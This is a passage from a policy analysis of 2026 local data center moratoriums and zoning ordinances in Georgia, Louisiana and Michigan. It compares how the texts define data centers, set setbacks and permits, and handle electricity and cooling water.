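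In April, between those two steps, the planning staff produced a report on data centers. It drew on the codes of other Georgia local governments and on information from Georgia Power, Amazon, OpenAI and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group. These companies and the trade group know a lot about how much power data centers need, but they have a commercial interest in cities allowing them. The other Georgia codes were a useful check because the governments that wrote them had already dealt with neighbors' objections.

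In March, the council extended the original 90-day moratorium, which was due to end on April 12 and would have left little or no time for hearings after the report. In May, the planning commission discussed data centers but did not vote, according to *Planning Commission Meeting*. On June 4, it considered the text amendment at a special meeting and unanimously deferred it to June 16. Hoodline's *Roswell Doubles Down on Data Center Freeze as City Pumps the Brakes* (2026) reported that staff would ask the mayor and council for another extension.

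*Planning Commission Regular Meeting* lists the draft on the commission's agenda again on June 16, but it is unclear what the commission decided. Later that month, a council agenda summarized in *Mayor and Council* included a resolution to extend the moratorium by 90 days, to September 20. If the council adopted it, the moratorium would last 251 days in total, nearly three times its original length.

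What happened after September 20 is uncertain. On October 6, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution published *Atlanta suburb considers, then bans data centers* (2026), but the headline does not name the suburb. The date would fit Roswell, but several other communities around Atlanta were also working on data center rules, including DeKalb County, whose extended moratorium was due to end in late September. The headline is therefore weak evidence that Roswell banned data centers.

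If Roswell's moratorium expired without new rules, data centers were still prohibited there, according to the planning staff's reading of the code. Early in the year, the commission approved a definition of computer or data processing facilities. If the council adopted it, developers might find it harder to argue that the code allows data centers.

### New Orleans

The New Orleans City Planning Commission scheduled one hearing on both of the council's January motions. Its *City Planning Commission Public Hearing Notice* (2026) set the hearing for March 24 and listed the permanent rules and the interim zoning district as separate dockets. Residents had until March 16 to send written comments.

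The planning staff then asked for more time to work on the permanent rules, and in April the council gave them six months. The commission's new deadline was October 23, after which the council apparently had 120 days to act. If both had used all their time, the council might not have voted until February 20, 2027. By then, the one-year hold under the January motion could have expired.

The New Orleans City Planning Commission staff wrote in July that data centers mainly affect electricity and water supplies, which the zoning ordinance generally does not regulate. Entergy New Orleans, the electric utility, decides whether it can supply a new building. The city's permit office does little more than confirm, where necessary, that Entergy has provided a letter. Planners working without the utilities could easily have written requirements that nobody at City Hall could check.

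Staff first consulted city agencies and outside companies, including DartPoints, which stores the city government's data in Baton Rouge. They also heard from officials in Chicago, Austin, Lansing and other cities. They could not directly reach any of the companies that operate data centers in downtown New Orleans.

Staff used the extra time to convene a working group, which met on May 13, June 17 and July 8. Entergy and the Sewerage and Water Board took part, along with the council, its utility regulatory office and the departments that handle permits and city property. The list of participants includes no residents or advocacy groups.

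In January, council member Jason Hughes promised to insist on "meaningful community input" before any zoning changes moved forward, according to the New Orleans City Council. Residents could speak at the commission's hearings, but they had no seat in the group that helped write the rules. The Alliance for Affordable Energy says it gave planning staff a position paper during the week before July 27 (AAE, 2026). The staff report is dated July 21, so the paper may have arrived too late to change much.

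The planning commission discussed the staff's recommendations on July 28. Axios reported that few people attended and that the commissioners seemed ready to approve the recommendations, but a procedural problem delayed the vote until August 25. The commissioners then postponed it again, apparently at the August meeting, after a lively public comment period. Verite News' *City Planning Commission defers data center recommendations again* attributes the second delay to new concerns about water. Those concerns came late, given that the water board had been part of the working group.

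Also in August, the council adopted temporary citywide restrictions on new data centers, according to Mckendry. This was presumably the ordinance creating the interim zoning district, a process the council began with its January motion. The moratorium was expected to last until the middle of 2027. If the council used both 180-day extensions allowed by the zoning ordinance, the moratorium could continue until the middle of 2028. New data centers would then have been on hold for about two and a half years, nearly as long as the building ban at Lake Tahoe that the Supreme Court considered in 2002.

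Council members said in January that the temporary ban would probably become permanent, WWNO (2026) reported. The proposal the council outlined on December 3 would permanently ban only data centers above 80,000 square feet, a stricter limit than the 100,000 square feet planning staff had recommended. It is unclear whether the planning commission voted on the staff's version.

By early December, the council had not voted on the proposal. After ten months, the pause had produced detailed proposals but no permanent rules.

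### The City of Saline

Saline's resolution gave staff a more limited task, because they could bring the council a plan for new rules instead of finished rules. The moratorium is due to end in January 2027 unless the council extends it.

Municipal lawyer Christopher Patterson called six months to a year a tight timeline for this work, and he described the usual steps to Michigan Public. A community first consults its master plan to see where data centers could fit in principle. It then chooses zoning districts and writes standards, often using studies of water, electrical capacity and noise. If Saline's staff have completed only a plan by January, most of those steps may remain.

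City Manager Dan Swallow said an extension would require progress, and a draft definition and a public hearing date would be reasonable evidence of it. Without something similar, the city would struggle to argue that it needed more time, especially since no known application was complicating its work.

Saline can learn from other communities. Michigan Public counted at least 52 in the state that had adopted data center moratoriums, and some will finish their rules before Saline does. Staff would have to borrow zoning standards more carefully than they borrowed the moratorium resolution, because a noise limit or setback that works in a rural township may leave no usable site in a small city and lead to a claim of exclusionary zoning.

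The state could also give Saline more time. Michigan senators have proposed a one-year statewide moratorium, and a separate group of bills would impose stricter requirements on data centers. Saline would still have to write its own zoning ordinance if any of these bills passed. Michael Homier, another lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that a community with no rules for an emerging land use owes it to residents to develop them.

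If Saline's moratorium expires before the council adopts new rules, the city will have to handle any new annexation request under the ones that worried Mayor Brian Marl in January.

### Do temporary moratoriums become rolling bans?

A council can keep data centers out by repeatedly extending a moratorium, without ever voting for a ban. Marietta, northwest of Atlanta, provides some of the best evidence of this. In July 2026, the city paused new applications through the end of the year. 95.5 WSB's *Marietta pauses new data center applications through end of year* (2026) described the city as one of several local governments taking time to review zoning and the effects of data centers.

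East Cobb News reported that residents had been protesting against two possible sites. At one, near Interstate 75, Prime Storage wanted to convert part of a storage facility into a data center. The other, off Bells Ferry Road, was already zoned for a data center, but nobody had proposed one there. The moratorium did not apply to the Prime Storage project. The council had put off its decision on that project and planned to reconsider it in August.

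On November 12, seven weeks before the moratorium was due to end, the Marietta council voted unanimously to extend it through December 31, 2027. The extension was twice as long as the original pause. The council also set aside a proposed amendment to the zoning code that dealt with data centers, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026).

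The vote came after residents complained about data centers and how the city had handled discussions of them, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). More public consultation would justify some delay, but it is hard to see why it would take until the end of 2027 when an amendment had already been drafted. The long extension looks at least partly like a way to avoid a difficult vote.

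Still, Marietta had a practical reason to keep some kind of pause. If the moratorium had ended with the old code in place, a developer could have applied to build on the Bells Ferry Road land. A shorter extension with a date for reconsidering the amendment would also have prevented that, and it would have given the city a stronger defense if a developer sued.

In August, commissioners in surrounding Cobb County also extended their moratorium by six months, to February 24, 2027. No developer had formally proposed a data center in the unincorporated area that the county zones.

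The county's explanation was a gap in its 1972 zoning code, which "gives no consideration for this more modern land use," according to the commissioners' agenda. County officials considered data centers most similar to warehouses or private utilities, which are both allowed by right in light and heavy industrial districts. If the moratorium had expired in August, a developer might have obtained a data center permit without a vote by the commissioners.

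That is a strong reason for a moratorium, but it does not explain why the county needed another six months. Commissioners had heard about forthcoming ordinances at a work session the week before the vote, so staff were apparently making progress, but they had given no timetable for bringing the code amendments forward. North Carolina's moratorium law would have required the county to publish one.

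The table below shows how long each pause is or was due to last. The New Orleans total is based on the moratorium ending in mid-2027, and Cobb County's first period is inferred from its six-month extension.

| Place | First period | Latest known end date | Approximate total | Permanent rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roswell | 90 days | September 20, 2026, under the June resolution | 8 months | Drafted; outcome unclear |
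| New Orleans | One year | Mid-2027 | 17 to 19 months | Proposed in December 2026 |
| City of Saline | One year | January 2027 | 12 months | Unclear |
| Marietta | Almost six months | December 31, 2027 | 18 months | Amendment tabled |
| Cobb County | About six months | February 24, 2027 | 12 months | In preparation |

A moratorium's length alone is a poor test of whether it has become a ban. New Orleans's pause may last about as long as Marietta's, but its staff used the first six months to consult the utilities and write a detailed draft. The council then turned to its own proposal. If it votes on that proposal in the next few months, it can end the moratorium early. But if it adopts nothing and keeps extending the moratorium, the delay will be much harder to attribute to study.

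Roswell's extensions are also easier to defend than Marietta's. Each was for about three months, and in that time staff finished a report and took a draft to the planning commission. But the original 90 days were probably too short for staff to study an unfamiliar land use, draft rules and take them through hearings. If the council had chosen six or nine months at the start, it might have needed fewer extensions and attracted less suspicion.

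Birmingham, Alabama, finished its ordinance before its first deadline. The city suspended new data center development for six months on March 3, 2026. A presentation for the planning commission, City of Birmingham's *Data Center Draft Ordinance Planning Commission Public Hearing* (2026), lists a workshop on March 11 and a public hearing on March 18. The city adopted the ordinance by the middle of June.

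Birmingham's council adopted the ordinance, which set 20 requirements for future hyperscale data centers, after hours of public debate (Blevins, 2026, *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*). The city had a draft ready for a hearing about two weeks after the suspension began, so staff had probably been working on it beforehand, while Roswell and New Orleans began their studies after their councils imposed a pause.

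A local government can also write its rules without a pause, as St. Charles Parish, near New Orleans, decided to do. Sponsors proposed a 12-month moratorium and later cut it to eight months, but the parish council rejected it 5-3 on April 6, 2026, according to *Louisiana Moratoria*. The parish president indicated that a data center zoning ordinance would come back for consideration. This avoids the risk of a rolling ban, but a developer may apply before the ordinance is ready, though the inventory lists no specific project in the parish.

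## How do the new ordinances define data centers, and where do they allow them?

Statesboro, a city in southeast Georgia, has adopted data center rules, apparently without imposing a moratorium first. Its council approved them 3-1 on June 2, 2026, when nobody had proposed a data center there, according to the Statesboro Herald. The rules apply only inside the city. Surrounding Bulloch County had extended its moratorium on unincorporated land and was considering a ban, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Statesboro Council Approves Data Center Ordinance in 3-1 Vote*.

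Most of the comparable texts are drafts. DeKalb County, east of Atlanta, had a moratorium by January 2026, WSB-TV reported. Community councils had already reviewed a version of the county staff's zoning text amendment in August 2025. The county revised the draft on January 22 (DeKalb County, 2026) and changed it again before commissioners rejected it in June. In Michigan, the planning firm McKenna wrote *Zoning Revisions Regarding Data Centers* (2026) for Williamstown Township in Ingham County.

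| Place | Text | Status | Moratorium first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statesboro, Georgia | Ordinance 2026-01 | Adopted June 2, 2026 | Apparently not |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | January 2026 draft and a later version | Rejected June 23, 2026 | Yes |
| Roswell, Georgia | June 2026 draft | Outcome unclear | Yes |
| Coweta County, Georgia | Permanent rules unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Williamstown Township, Michigan | March 30, 2026 draft | Adoption unclear | Unclear |
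| New Orleans, Louisiana | July staff draft and December council proposal | Neither adopted by early December 2026 | Yes |
| City of Saline, Michigan | No known draft | Moratorium due to end in January 2027 | Yes |

### What counts as a data center

DeKalb's January draft has the broadest definition. It covers any "physical room, building, or facility" that houses equipment for running applications or managing data, even if that is not the property's main purpose, so a school's server closet would qualify. The draft allows accessory data centers, those that serve another main use, only in two office districts and only if they are smaller than 2,000 square feet. Read literally, this would bar a school or bank in any other district from having a server room unless another part of the code allowed it, which the drafters surely did not intend.

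City of Statesboro's *Ordinance 2026-01* (2026) avoids this problem by defining a data center campus as a "principal use facility" that needs significant equipment for cooling, ventilation and emergency power. The definition expressly excludes a bank's internal server room. Server rooms that serve an office or institution are allowed by right if they take up no more than 15 percent of the building's floor area and all their equipment is indoors.

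A hospital with a 3,000-square-foot server room would need a special permit in DeKalb's office districts, because the room is over 2,000 square feet. In Statesboro, where the limit is 15 percent of the building, the hospital could have the room by right if the building had at least 20,000 square feet. Under the same rule, a 900,000-square-foot office complex could claim a server room of 135,000 square feet, which is larger than many data centers. The city's best response would be that the ordinance allows only "small-scale" accessory facilities, but the ordinance does not define that term.

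Williamstown Township bases its threshold on electricity instead. Its draft requires only site plan approval, an administrative check of the layout, for data centers that serve a specific business and draw less than 150 kilowatts (kW). It says such facilities typically occupy less than 5,000 square feet, but at Nichols's range of floor area per megawatt, 150 kW would supply only 750 to 1,800 square feet. The hospital's server room would probably exceed the power limit.

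The texts also differ on cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital currency by performing calculations. Statesboro excludes it from its definition of a data center. The Georgia Virtue describes this as leaving mining out of what the city permits, which was probably the council's aim. However, the exclusion also exempts mining from the data center rules, including the size cap and the required special permit. Whether anyone could open a mining facility depends on the rest of the code, as it did for data centers before the city defined them. The DeKalb and Williamstown drafts do not mention mining, but their definitions are broad enough to include it. New Orleans's interim district expressly covers "data mining facilities," which is safer than relying on a broad definition.

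### Floor area, acres and megawatts

DeKalb's five classes depend mainly on floor area. The January draft set them as follows.

| DeKalb class | Size | Substation |
|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Under 2,000 square feet | Not allowed |
| Minor | Under 20,000 square feet | Not allowed |
| Medium | 20,000 to 99,999 square feet | Optional |
| Major | 100,000 to 499,999 square feet | Required by the definition |
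| Campus | At least 500,000 square feet in total | Not specified |

A substation converts high-voltage electricity to the lower voltages a building can use, so its presence is a rough sign of a large load. The draft also defines "load" and "megawatt" but uses neither to set the classes.

Floor area is easy to check on a building plan, but it is a weaker measure of electricity use. DeKalb's staff estimated that a data center could use up to 150 watts per square foot, or 12 MW for 80,000 square feet. Nichols's range works out to 83 to 200 watts per square foot. Two buildings of the same size could therefore have very different effects on the grid, and an operator could later install denser computers without adding floor space.

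Statesboro classifies data centers by the size of their sites. An edge data center may occupy up to 50 acres, and anything on a larger site generally falls into the hyperscale class, which the ordinance bans. The edge class has no limit on floor area or power. A single-story building of 500,000 square feet covers less than 12 acres, so it could fit easily on a 50-acre site, and by Nichols's estimate it could hold 42 to 100 MW of computing load. Roswell's staff would have put the top of that range in their hyperscale class, and DeKalb's draft would have classified the building as a campus.

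The term "edge data center" can mean very different things in different places. In Williamstown, an edge data center typically uses less than 150 kW. In Statesboro, a developer generally needs at least 10 acres to build an edge data center, though the city can waive the minimum for a developer who reuses an existing building. Mayor Jonathan McCollar has suggested a vacant Winn-Dixie shopping center as a location.

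The planning commission unanimously recommended a version of the ordinance that allowed hyperscale data centers on up to 200 acres, the Statesboro Herald reported. The council removed that permission before the final vote but kept the definition, which describes hyperscale buildings as "no greater than 500,000 square feet." That limit made sense when the draft allowed them. Now that the ordinance prohibits them, an even larger building on more than 50 acres does not quite fit the definition, although the separate 50-acre cap should still stop it.

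Megawatts are the most direct measure of a data center's demand on the grid, but city staff usually cannot check them without the utility's help. The ordinance also has to specify whether the figure covers the computers alone or the whole facility. A facility with 20 MW of computers needs more than 20 MW from the grid, because its cooling and other equipment also use power.

Using two measures can help an ordinance cover more data centers. City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) proposes separate thresholds for electrical capacity and for the floor area of converted industrial buildings, so it would cover a large warehouse conversion even if the owner reported a small load. But requiring a building to exceed both thresholds, as New Orleans's July draft does, can leave gaps.

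### Districts and permits

The three most detailed texts send large data centers to quite different places.

| | Statesboro (adopted) | DeKalb, January draft (rejected) | Williamstown (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts for large data centers | Office, highway commercial, light industrial and mixed-use | Light and heavy industrial | Green Zone planned development district |
| Approval | Special use permit | Special land use permit, with an exception for some old industrial sites | Planned development approval |
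| Distance from homes | 75 feet | 500 feet, or 300 feet along a major road | 300 feet |
| Distance from other property | 60 feet | 500 feet from county parks and trails; 100-foot buffer beside non-industrial land | 150 feet; 100 feet at the front |

Statesboro requires a council vote on every data center campus. City Manager Charles Penny told residents that if the council decided it did not want a data center, "we just won't have one." That may overstate the council's freedom. A developer who met every standard could challenge a permit refusal in court, and the council would need to give a reason beyond a general dislike of data centers.

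DeKalb's January draft would have let developers build minor and medium data centers by right in industrial districts. In office districts, the same buildings would have needed a special land use permit, the county's name for conditional approval. Major and campus data centers would have needed that permit even on industrial land, and the county's long-term plan had to designate the site for industry. The draft barred all data centers from activity centers, where the county wants denser development, and kept the two largest classes at least half a mile from major transit stops. Staff reasoned that these buildings employ few people and are closed to the public, so they would waste land that could be used for development that brings passengers to the trains.

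The later version was stricter. As DeKalb County summarized it, medium data centers would need a special permit in industrial districts too, the required distance from parks would rise to 750 feet, and the transit rule would apply to every data center. A campus could not exceed one million square feet. Commissioners still voted it down, and county staff acknowledged that the project had not captured all of the community's concerns.

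The January draft still allowed very large projects without a vote in one case. A developer could redevelop a vacant industrial site by right, even as a data center campus, if the site had industrial buildings before the end of 2024 and no active business license in the previous six months. The project could not expand the building footprint or paved area by more than 25 percent, and no part of the site could be within 500 feet of residentially zoned land unless a major road separated them. This gave developers a reason to reuse old industrial land instead of clearing trees, but it also meant that residents would have no hearing on some of the biggest projects.

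Williamstown's approach is simpler because it has only one district for anything large. Its draft adds hyperscale, colocation and container data centers to the uses listed for the Green Zone. Container data centers are prefabricated units that people often use temporarily at construction sites and in disaster areas, according to the draft. Under the proposed rules, even one emergency unit would need planned development approval and a removal plan. An exemption for small temporary units would be sensible.

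### How far from homes?

The Data Center Coalition told Roswell that it considers a distance of 100 to 200 feet from homes reasonable. Oddly, Statesboro's ordinance, the only one of the three that has been adopted, requires only 75 feet, while the Williamstown and DeKalb drafts would require more than the Coalition suggests. Within the 75 feet, Statesboro requires a 50-foot strip of trees and shrubs, along with an opaque wall or fence at least 8 feet high facing homes, schools and similar neighbors.

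These setbacks greatly affect how much land a developer can use. Suppose the 40-acre site from the beginning is a square, 1,320 feet on each side, with houses adjoining it on every side. A 75-foot setback leaves about 31 acres for buildings. The coalition's range would leave between 19 and 29 acres. Williamstown's 300 feet leaves 12 acres, and DeKalb's 500 feet leaves a little more than two.

DeKalb's rule would be even stricter in practice, because the county would measure from the edge of any structure, parking lot or driveway to the neighbor's property line. A site with homes on every side could not have a driveway to the street. The board could reduce the distance as part of a special land use permit. A developer building a small data center by right would not need that permit, but would apparently have to apply for one to get a reduction.

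The 500-foot rule applied only in industrial districts. A medium data center in an office district could have been closer to homes if it had a special permit and met the usual buffers in the county's zoning code. DeKalb's commissioners would have decided those projects individually, but it is still strange to require the longest distance in the districts that best suit data centers.

DeKalb's staff also hoped that keeping data centers away from homes would prevent them from clustering and overloading parts of the water system. But the rule might cause clustering if only a few industrial areas are far enough from houses, because developers would compete for land in those areas. To prevent clusters, the draft would have had to set a minimum distance between data centers, which it did not do.

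Williamstown's draft also limits location through its section on fuel tanks, which must be at least 500 feet from every property line and road. A square site would need sides of at least 1,000 feet, an area of about 23 acres, to fit a tank. A smaller lot could meet the 300-foot building setback but have no permitted place to store diesel for the generators.

The ordinances and drafts also regulate how data centers look. Statesboro limits the main buildings to 65 feet, and DeKalb's draft would have allowed 75 feet in industrial districts, both well above the 30 feet that a single-story data center needs. DeKalb's draft would also have required medium and larger data centers near a public road to have windows across at least 30 percent of their ground-floor front, though murals could count for part of that. DeKalb's staff acknowledged that operators avoid windows for security reasons. Williamstown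 would accept fake windows where real ones are impractical.

### A 20 MW building under each text

A data center of 20 MW and 134,000 square feet, which matches the DeKalb staff's estimate of 150 watts per square foot, would be a fairly ordinary commercial facility. Almost every jurisdiction would treat the same proposal differently from the others.

| Text | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statesboro (adopted) | Edge, on a site of 10 to 50 acres | Needs a special use permit |
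| DeKalb, January draft (rejected) | Major, if it has a substation | Needs a special land use permit in an industrial district; by right on some vacant industrial sites |
| Williamstown (draft) | Colocation, if it rents space to several companies | Needs planned development approval in the Green Zone |
| New Orleans, July staff draft | None | Neither expressly allowed nor expressly prohibited |
| New Orleans, December proposal | Above the 80,000-square-foot limit | Prohibited |
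| Roswell (draft) | Colocation, in the staff's April report | Unclear under the draft; prohibited under the old code, as staff read it |
| City of Saline | None | The city cannot accept the application during the moratorium |

In Statesboro, the building could replace a shopping center or stand beside houses if the council agreed and the building met the other standards. In DeKalb, the 500-foot rule might rule it out before any vote. On the 40-acre site with homes on every side, the usable square in the middle would be 102,400 square feet, too small for a single-story building of this size. A two-story building could fit, but the square would also have to hold its outdoor equipment.

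A data center too large for DeKalb's medium class would not meet the definition of a major data center if the utility could supply it without a substation. The later version created a similar problem for smaller buildings, because it defined a medium data center as one that "does not have a substation." A 60,000-square-foot data center with a substation would then have had no class.

Williamstown's draft could treat two data centers differently because of their tenants, even if neighbors would notice no difference between them. A 20 MW building that rents space to many businesses fits the colocation class, which typically uses 10 to 60 MW. The same building would be an enterprise data center if one company built it for its own computers. But the draft's simple approval route covers only enterprise data centers under 150 kW, and its Green Zone rules do not list enterprise data centers. The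 company could argue that no special rules apply, and the township could answer that its code therefore does not allow the building.

In New Orleans, the building fits neither the medium nor the large class in the July draft. It is too big for the medium class, but it uses exactly 20 MW, and the large class covers only buildings that use more than that. The council's December proposal would solve the problem by defining the classes by floor area alone. For now, the interim district prevents the city from approving the building under any of these rules.

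### Splitting a project to stay under a threshold

To avoid a stricter class, a developer can shrink the project slightly, divide it among several lots or build it in phases. Fitting the 20 MW facility into 99,000 square feet would take about 200 watts per square foot, around the top of Nichols's range. Under DeKalb's January draft, the smaller building could then count as a medium data center, which is allowed by right, instead of a major one, which needs a vote.

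DeKalb's draft counted outdoor equipment as floor area, including substations and the yards that hold electrical and cooling machinery, so moving a machine outside would not reduce a data center's official size. The draft also required a special permit to expand any existing data center building, so an owner could not open a small one by right and then keep adding to it. An owner who replaced old servers with more powerful ones without expanding the building would not need that permit.

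The draft's definition of a campus counts neighboring buildings together, even if the developer builds them in phases, but in January it covered only projects of at least 500,000 square feet. A developer could have proposed five neighboring buildings of 90,000 square feet each, 450,000 in all, and described each one as a medium data center. The county could have replied that its floor-area rule covers the whole "data center development," which suggests that staff should add the buildings together. It would have been better to state this rule in the definition of each class.

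According to the county's summary, the later version drops the minimum size for a campus and requires a special permit for medium data centers, so a developer would gain little by splitting a large project into medium ones. Separating the buildings might still help, because a campus has to be "geographically contiguous." A developer could argue that a road or a strip of land owned by someone else makes the buildings non-contiguous.

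Statesboro has no explicit rule for counting neighboring lots together. The mayor said the city has one 300-acre tract. Its owner could try to divide it into six 50-acre lots and seek permission for an edge data center on each. The city could treat the lots as a single campus of more than 50 acres, and therefore an unlawful hyperscale facility. Each lot would also need its own special use permit, so the council would see the pattern. The same wording would be much easier to exploit in a by-right system.

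Thresholds in megawatts have the same weakness. Montgomery County's *Data Centers Five potential amendments for ZTA 1 26*, from Maryland, contains a proposed definition for facilities greater than 20 MW, so the example building, at exactly 20 MW, would fall outside it. The definition does include substations, cooling, fuel storage and on-site power generation, which would stop a developer from presenting those parts as a separate project. A local government could also address phasing by counting the full load the developer has requested from the utility, including load for later buildings on adjoining land.

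## What do the ordinances require on electricity and water?

Zoning can keep a data center away from houses, but it usually cannot decide what the center pays for power or who pays for the new lines that serve it. State commissions regulate those matters for most privately owned utilities. Local governments often have more control over water because many own the water system. WSB Radio reported that Coweta County, Georgia, approved guidelines covering noise, land use and water, but the reported list does not mention electricity.

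### What can zoning control?

A council can reject a site because its infrastructure is inadequate, ask for a letter from the utility, or attach conditions to a permit. It generally cannot set electric rates or order a utility to refuse a customer. DeKalb County's planning staff wrote that their draft did not regulate matters that belong to other agencies.

In Saline Township, for example, a consent judgment limits the data center's noise and water use, but state regulators approved the power contracts. Residents who worried about their electric bills had to take that concern to the regulators.

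The Georgia Public Service Commission regulates Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility. On January 23, 2025, the commission approved a rule for new customers that use more than 100 MW. Roswell's planning staff misdated the rule to January 2026. The rule lets Georgia Power set nonstandard terms for these customers, such as longer contracts and minimum bills, and charge them for the lines and equipment they need. The commission can also review the contracts. The rule is meant to protect households from paying for equipment if a data center closes early or uses less power than its owner predicted.

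Many data centers fall below the rule's 100 MW threshold. Roswell's colocation class ends at 90 MW, so the rule would cover only hyperscale projects there. A large edge data center in Statesboro could also fall below the threshold. The rule also does not cover customers of Georgia's electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities, because the commission does not set their rates. A city cannot fill these gaps with its own rates, but it can ask a developer to disclose the load and show how the utility will recover its costs.

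New Orleans has an unusual advantage because its city council regulates Entergy New Orleans. The council could set special terms for large customers, including deposits, minimum bills and charges for leaving early. Those terms would apply even to a data center in an existing office building that needed no new zoning approval. They would also avoid arguments over whether a building full of servers is an office, since the utility would only need to measure its power use.

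The council's January motion on permanent rules dealt only with zoning. It would make sense for the council to use its power over utility rates as well. But that power does not extend to other parishes, where the state commission normally regulates private utilities. It also does not cover water, which is the responsibility of a separate public body, the Sewerage and Water Board.

A state can coordinate its permits with its utility rules more easily than a town can. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, report that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on July 14 pausing permits for data centers that draw 50 MW or more. The state plans to use the pause, which can last up to a year, to write rules that protect the grid and electricity customers, among other things.

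### Electricity: proof of supply and promises to pay

The three most detailed local texts differ most on how much the utility must commit to and when.

| | Statesboro (adopted) | DeKalb, January draft (rejected) | Williamstown (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of supply | Optional preliminary letter so that the project can be studied | Confirmation that talks are under way, then that the utility will provide service | Verification that the system can meet normal and peak demand |
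| Disclosure of load | No stated requirement for electricity | Projected daily load and peak demand | No separate requirement |
| Cost of upgrades | No specific rule | No specific rule | Itemized, with a promise to absorb related rate increases |
| Renewable power | Mentioned only as a purpose | At least 10 percent of power use | Not in its electrical rules |

One purpose of the City of Statesboro ordinance is to protect the reliability and "cost-stability" of utility systems, but it doesn't require developers to state how many megawatts a project will use. It is stricter about natural gas, which some data centers burn to generate their own power. Developers must report how much gas they need and get a "will serve letter" from the city's public utilities director. The council can still ask about electricity when it considers a special use permit, but requiring the figure in the ordinance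 would give developers a clearer idea of what to prepare.

The ordinance also requires developers to show that a project will benefit the city economically. Developers who cannot show this must pay for or build neighborhood improvements related to the data center's impact. A data center that benefits the city economically could therefore strain the grid and owe nothing under this clause.

DeKalb's draft required proof in two steps. Before applying for a special land use permit, a developer had to confirm in writing that it was working with the utility. Before applying to clear the land, it had to show that the power company had agreed to provide service. This order is sensible because a utility may not want to reserve capacity for a project the county could still reject. It also means commissioners would vote before knowing for certain that power was available.

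Williamstown Township would ask for more at the start, requiring the utility to verify that it could serve the data center at peak times "without any disruption in electrical service to other customers." A careful utility might refuse to guarantee that, since even a well-run grid has outages. A promise to meet ordinary reliability standards would be easier to get and probably just as useful.

The township's draft also requires the developer to "absorb all rate increases related to upgrading the electrical infrastructure." The aim is reasonable, but the clause would be hard to enforce. Utilities usually spread the cost of equipment across many customers through rates that the state commission approves. The township could not easily work out how much of a household's bill came from one data center, and the draft does not specify whom the developer would pay. It does require an itemized list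 of upgrades showing who will pay for each, which officials could check against the developer's contract with the utility.

These letters show that a utility can supply the power, but not that doing so is good for its other customers. Investor-owned utilities usually earn a return on what they build, so they have a reason to welcome a large new load.

Jackson and Bernard describe a guide from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, that tells officials which signs suggest an application is for a data center, including high electricity and water use and a vague description such as "technology park." A code that required load figures from every large industrial applicant would also make staff more likely to notice a data center that the developer had called something else.

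The draft in City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development* (2026) would pause data centers of 10 MW or more, while the state thresholds are 50 MW in New York and 100 MW in Georgia. Savannah's draft would therefore cover a 20 MW building that neither state rule does. At the DeKalb staff's estimate of 150 watts per square foot, 10 MW corresponds to about 67,000 square feet, 50 MW to 333,000 and 100 MW to 667,000.

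### What would 10 percent renewable power require?

DeKalb's draft would have required every data center to plan for solar panels, small wind turbines or other renewable sources that offset at least 10 percent of its power use. For a 20 MW data center running at full load, that is an average of 2 MW. Solar panels produce around a fifth to a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a data center using only solar would need 8 to 10 MW of panels. These could occupy 40 to 100 acres, but a 134,000-square-foot roof might hold only 2 or 3 MW.

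Most developers would therefore have to get much of the power elsewhere. The draft does not specify whether buying renewable power from a distant solar farm would count. If it does, many companies could comply fairly easily, though the purchase would do little to relieve local power lines. Otherwise, the rule could exclude data centers from smaller sites even though the commissioners never decided to do so.

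The draft also allowed a medium or larger data center to be up to 150 feet tall, twice the usual limit in industrial districts, if it offset at least 45 percent of its energy use. A 20 MW data center would need 36 to 45 MW of solar panels to qualify.

### How does cooling trade water for electricity?

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and in many large data centers the heat then passes into a loop of chilled water. Outdoor equipment finally releases the heat.

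An evaporative system often removes heat with a cooling tower, where some of the water turns to vapor and carries heat away. This uses little electricity, but the operator must keep adding water. A dry system blows air over sealed coils, and in warm weather it usually needs compressors like those in an air conditioner. It uses almost no new water but more electricity, especially on hot afternoons when homes and offices are running air conditioning too. Tim Bruneau's objection to the cooling terms of the Saline Township settlement was therefore sound.

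The DeKalb staff report compares several cooling methods. Free cooling draws in cold outside air, which works best in places that stay cool. Computer-room air conditioning needs no water but much more energy. Immersion cooling submerges servers in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. It costs more to install than a closed-loop system, but it can save space and may save energy.

The staff cite a 70 percent reduction in water use for closed-loop systems and note that pumps must keep the water moving between servers and chillers. A reduction of only 70 percent suggests that some of these systems still evaporate water, because one that evaporates none should need very little after its first fill.

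### What counts as a closed loop?

Statesboro requires water-based cooling to use a closed loop, recycled water, or non-potable water. The ordinance does not define "closed loop," so a developer could run a sealed loop past the servers, transfer the heat to a separate cooling tower, and argue that the system complies. The city could answer that the rule covers the whole system and is meant to reduce drinking water use. But the ordinance's screening rules mention cooling towers, which suggests that its drafters expected some data centers to have them.

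DeKalb's January draft closed this gap by defining a closed-loop system as one that "shall not use evaporative cooling." But it also required all cooling *and ventilation* equipment to run on a closed loop. Read literally, this would prohibit free cooling, which brings in outside air and can save water and electricity. The definition also describes a loop filled with water but lists immersion cooling as an example, even though immersion systems surround the servers with a different fluid.

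According to DeKalb County, the later version would also have allowed other equipment "shown to decrease water usage" if the watershed department approved it. This would have made free cooling an option. But that version set no baseline for measuring the decrease, so a developer could have sought approval for an evaporative system by comparing it with an older, more wasteful one.

Williamstown's draft requires large data centers that cool with water to use a closed loop or recycled water. A developer could use an alternative by showing that it would have "no impact on potable water resources." As in Statesboro, the draft does not define a closed loop.

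Recycled water makes the closed-loop rule less important in both places. Using it saves drinking water, but a cooling tower still evaporates it, so it no longer returns to a river or aquifer. Neither text limits how much a data center may evaporate. Whether a town considers this a good use of treated wastewater may depend on how much it has and whether its river relies on that water in a dry summer.

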